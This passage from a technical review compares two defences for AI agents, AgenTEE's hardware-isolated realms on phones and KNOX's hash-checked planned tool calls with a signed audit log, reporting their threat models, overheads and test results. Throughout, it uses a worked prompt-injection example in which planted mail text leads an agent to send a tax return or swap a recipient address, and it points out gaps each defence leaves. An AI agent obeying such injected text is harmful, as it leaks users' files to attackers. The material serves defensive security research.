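Step 3 makes it harder to tell what an attestation proves. A realm's measurement covers the public image it starts from, but the company may send the agent's code afterwards. Abdollahi and colleagues do not explain how a bank's realm would check that code before giving the agent access to an account.

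### Whose secrets AgenTEE protects

AgenTEE mainly protects companies' secrets, partly from the device's owner. Abdollahi and colleagues want to support companies that would otherwise be reluctant to put a valuable model on a phone that a malicious user might control.

| Party | What the realms protect |
|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights and the model's working data |
| Agent developer | The code and standing instructions |
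| App provider | Credentials and the app's internal rules |
| User | Mail and files while a realm is processing them |

The model's working data includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. An attacker who could read the cache might reconstruct the agent's instructions or the user's mail, and one who could alter it might change the model's behaviour without changing the visible prompt.

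Keeping the agent's instructions secret can also benefit the user, because an attacker who knows them can write a more effective injection. But secrecy makes it hard for the user to find out what an agent on their own phone has been told to do.

The user's data gets less protection. Requests arrive through an app in the normal world, so a compromised operating system could read or change them before they reach the agent. It could presumably also read the answers on the screen. AgenTEE avoids this problem by assuming that users trust their devices and the software that delivers their requests, even though the companies involved do not. AgenTEE would still prevent malware from reading a private document inside the agent's realm, if the document arrived through a protected channel.

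### An overhead of about 5%, on a board without CCA

Abdollahi and colleagues report that AgenTEE adds less than 5.15% to the running time, compared with running the same agent and model as two ordinary processes. They measured how long two agents, a chatbot and a trip planner, waited for answers from two small models. The table gives the median time in seconds over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's overhead over processes |
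|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 | 284.9 | 289.6 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 | 169.0 | 170.8 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 | 473.3 | 485.2 | 4.9% |

The paper lists 4.08% for the last row, but its times give 4.9%, which is still within the reported limit. Much of the overhead comes from using virtual machines at all. AgenTEE added at most about 2.5% overhead compared with ordinary virtual machines.

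No hardware with CCA was on sale when the researchers ran these tests in early 2026, so they used OpenCCA, a prototype that reproduces CCA's functions on a cheap Arm board, the Radxa Rock 5B. They measured the times on the physical board, but it lacks CCA's hardware protection. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that the prototype cannot exactly predict the speed of future chips.

The waiting times are a bigger obstacle than the overhead. A trip plan from Llama 3.2 took about eight minutes, and that model is far smaller than the Qwen model that performed poorly in OpenClaw. A modern phone should be faster, and a planned extension to CCA would let realms use GPUs and other accelerators. The tests did not time calls to outside apps, so they show that isolating a model adds little overhead but do not show how a complete personal assistant would perform.

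### The mail request under AgenTEE

Suppose AgenTEE runs the agent, the model and a mail app in three realms and receives the usual mail request. As with Omega, attestation alone stops neither variant. The agent's call to send the tax return reaches the mail app through protected memory in variant A, as does the attacker's address in variant B.

AgenTEE would stop a different version of variant B, in which malware on the phone replaces Alice's address in the agent's memory. Its threat model does not cover text that manipulates the model, although Abdollahi and colleagues mention this danger in their introduction. To stop either mail attack, AgenTEE would need to check tool calls as well as isolate the software that makes them.

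### KNOX checks each call against a planned path

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines protected hardware with such checks, but runs on a server rather than a personal device. It is meant to let regulators test a company's AI model before release without access to the model's weights. The prototype uses Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Duddu and colleagues say the design could also work with Arm's CCA, but it would still need a GPU with its own hardware protection.

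KNOX borrows two ideas from the security of ordinary programs. Control-flow integrity prevents a program from jumping to a step outside its intended sequence. For an agent, that sequence is the tools it calls and their order, so the extra message in variant A violates control-flow integrity. Data-flow integrity restricts which data can influence a value, which for an agent is an input to a tool call. Variant B violates data-flow integrity but leaves the sequence of calls intact.

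A planning model sets the permitted path from the user's prompt, before the agent reads any outside content. Neither the user nor the regulator writes it. As in ACE, a stranger's text cannot change the plan, but KNOX makes the plan much more specific. The path is a list of tool calls,

*T* = ⟨*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ⟩

in which each *e* names a tool and its exact parameters. KNOX stores a hash of each call. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task and may read untrusted text. When it proposes a call α at position *j*, a reference monitor (the component that every call must pass through) allows it only if

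H(α) = H(*e*ⱼ)

where H is the hash function. A different tool, a changed parameter or a call in the wrong order gives a different hash, and KNOX blocks the call. After a match, the monitor moves on to the next call in the plan.

This comparison enforces data-flow integrity very strictly, because KNOX requires every checked value to be in the plan already. FIDES, by contrast, labels data and allows some untrusted values to enter a call. Both FIDES and PFI can check whether a recipient came from a trusted source, so Duddu and colleagues' claim that earlier work overlooks data-flow violations is too sweeping.

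KNOX applies further limits as the task runs. A language model judges whether a disclosure complies with the European Union's data protection law or the American health privacy law. The Linux kernel restricts which system functions, files and resources the tools can use, based on what the plan requires. Timeouts and other stop conditions can end a run.

For the regulator, KNOX records each proposed call and whether the monitor allowed it. It links the records in a chain of hashes:

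*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *seq*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Here, *seq*ᵢ is the record's position, *m*ᵢ is a hash of its content, and ‖ joins values. Changing or removing a record changes every later hash. The protected hardware signs the last hash, so a regulator can check the whole log afterwards. The signature does not directly prove that the kernel limits were active, and Duddu and colleagues leave such proof to future work.

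### Every deviation blocked, but no measure of completed tasks

For the tests, the researchers turned InjecAgent's descriptions of 333 tools into functions that return placeholder answers. A Qwen model wrote the plans, and Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with 8 to 14 billion parameters carried them out.

- **Tool calls:** With 200 harmless cases and 200 attacks, KNOX blocked every attempted deviation from the plan and allowed every call that matched it.
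- **System functions:** In 100 forbidden cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% because it cannot inspect what happens inside a running tool. The monitor and kernel limits together prevented all of them.
- **Privacy law:** The judging model blocked all the illegal disclosures attempted by the Llama and Ministral agents, but only 81.8% of those by the Gemma agent. It allowed 90–96% of the legal ones.

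The perfect score for tool calls follows from the design, because an exact comparison always detects a difference. It does not show that the planning model wrote a good plan or that a strict plan allows useful work. KNOX's tests did not measure how many tasks the agents completed. Duddu and colleagues argue that the share of blocked calls is enough for a regulator deciding whether a model is ready for release. Someone using an assistant to answer their mail also needs to know how often KNOX blocks the right action.

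The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time. The protected hardware causes a further slowdown, which the researchers estimated at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks. Writing the plan took 4.6 seconds for a single task and up to 37.7 seconds for the largest group of tasks.

### The mail request under KNOX

KNOX works well if the user supplies every detail. Suppose they write "read today's mail and send ~/Reports/quarterly.pdf to alice@work.example". A simplified plan would be:

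```
1  read_email   date = today
2  read_file    path = ~/Reports/quarterly.pdf
3  send_email   to = alice@work.example
                attachment = ~/Reports/quarterly.pdf
```

Both variants fail against this plan. In variant A, the call to send the tax return is not on the list. In variant B, the attacker's address changes the hash of the third call, so KNOX blocks that call without asking the user to spot a false address.

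The original request is harder because it leaves out the address and the file name, so the planning model would have to guess them. A wrong guess could block the correct call or send the wrong file. Adding a step to look up Alice in the user's contacts wouldn't help, because KNOX as described fixes the parameters before that step runs. ACE can handle this because its plan can pass the result of one call to the next.

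KNOX could leave the address and file name out of the hash, but then an attacker could change them. The paper's example raises a similar question about a message's text. The planned email specifies a recipient but no text, even though the agent must send a summary it has not yet written. The planner would have to predict the summary exactly if the hash covered the text, but leaving the text out would still let planted text influence what the recipient reads.

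A version of KNOX for personal assistants would also need to protect its records differently. The regulator receives the details of each call and the tool results, so in this example the record would include the user's mail. KNOX hides the model's weights from the regulator, but a user would probably care more about keeping the mail private.
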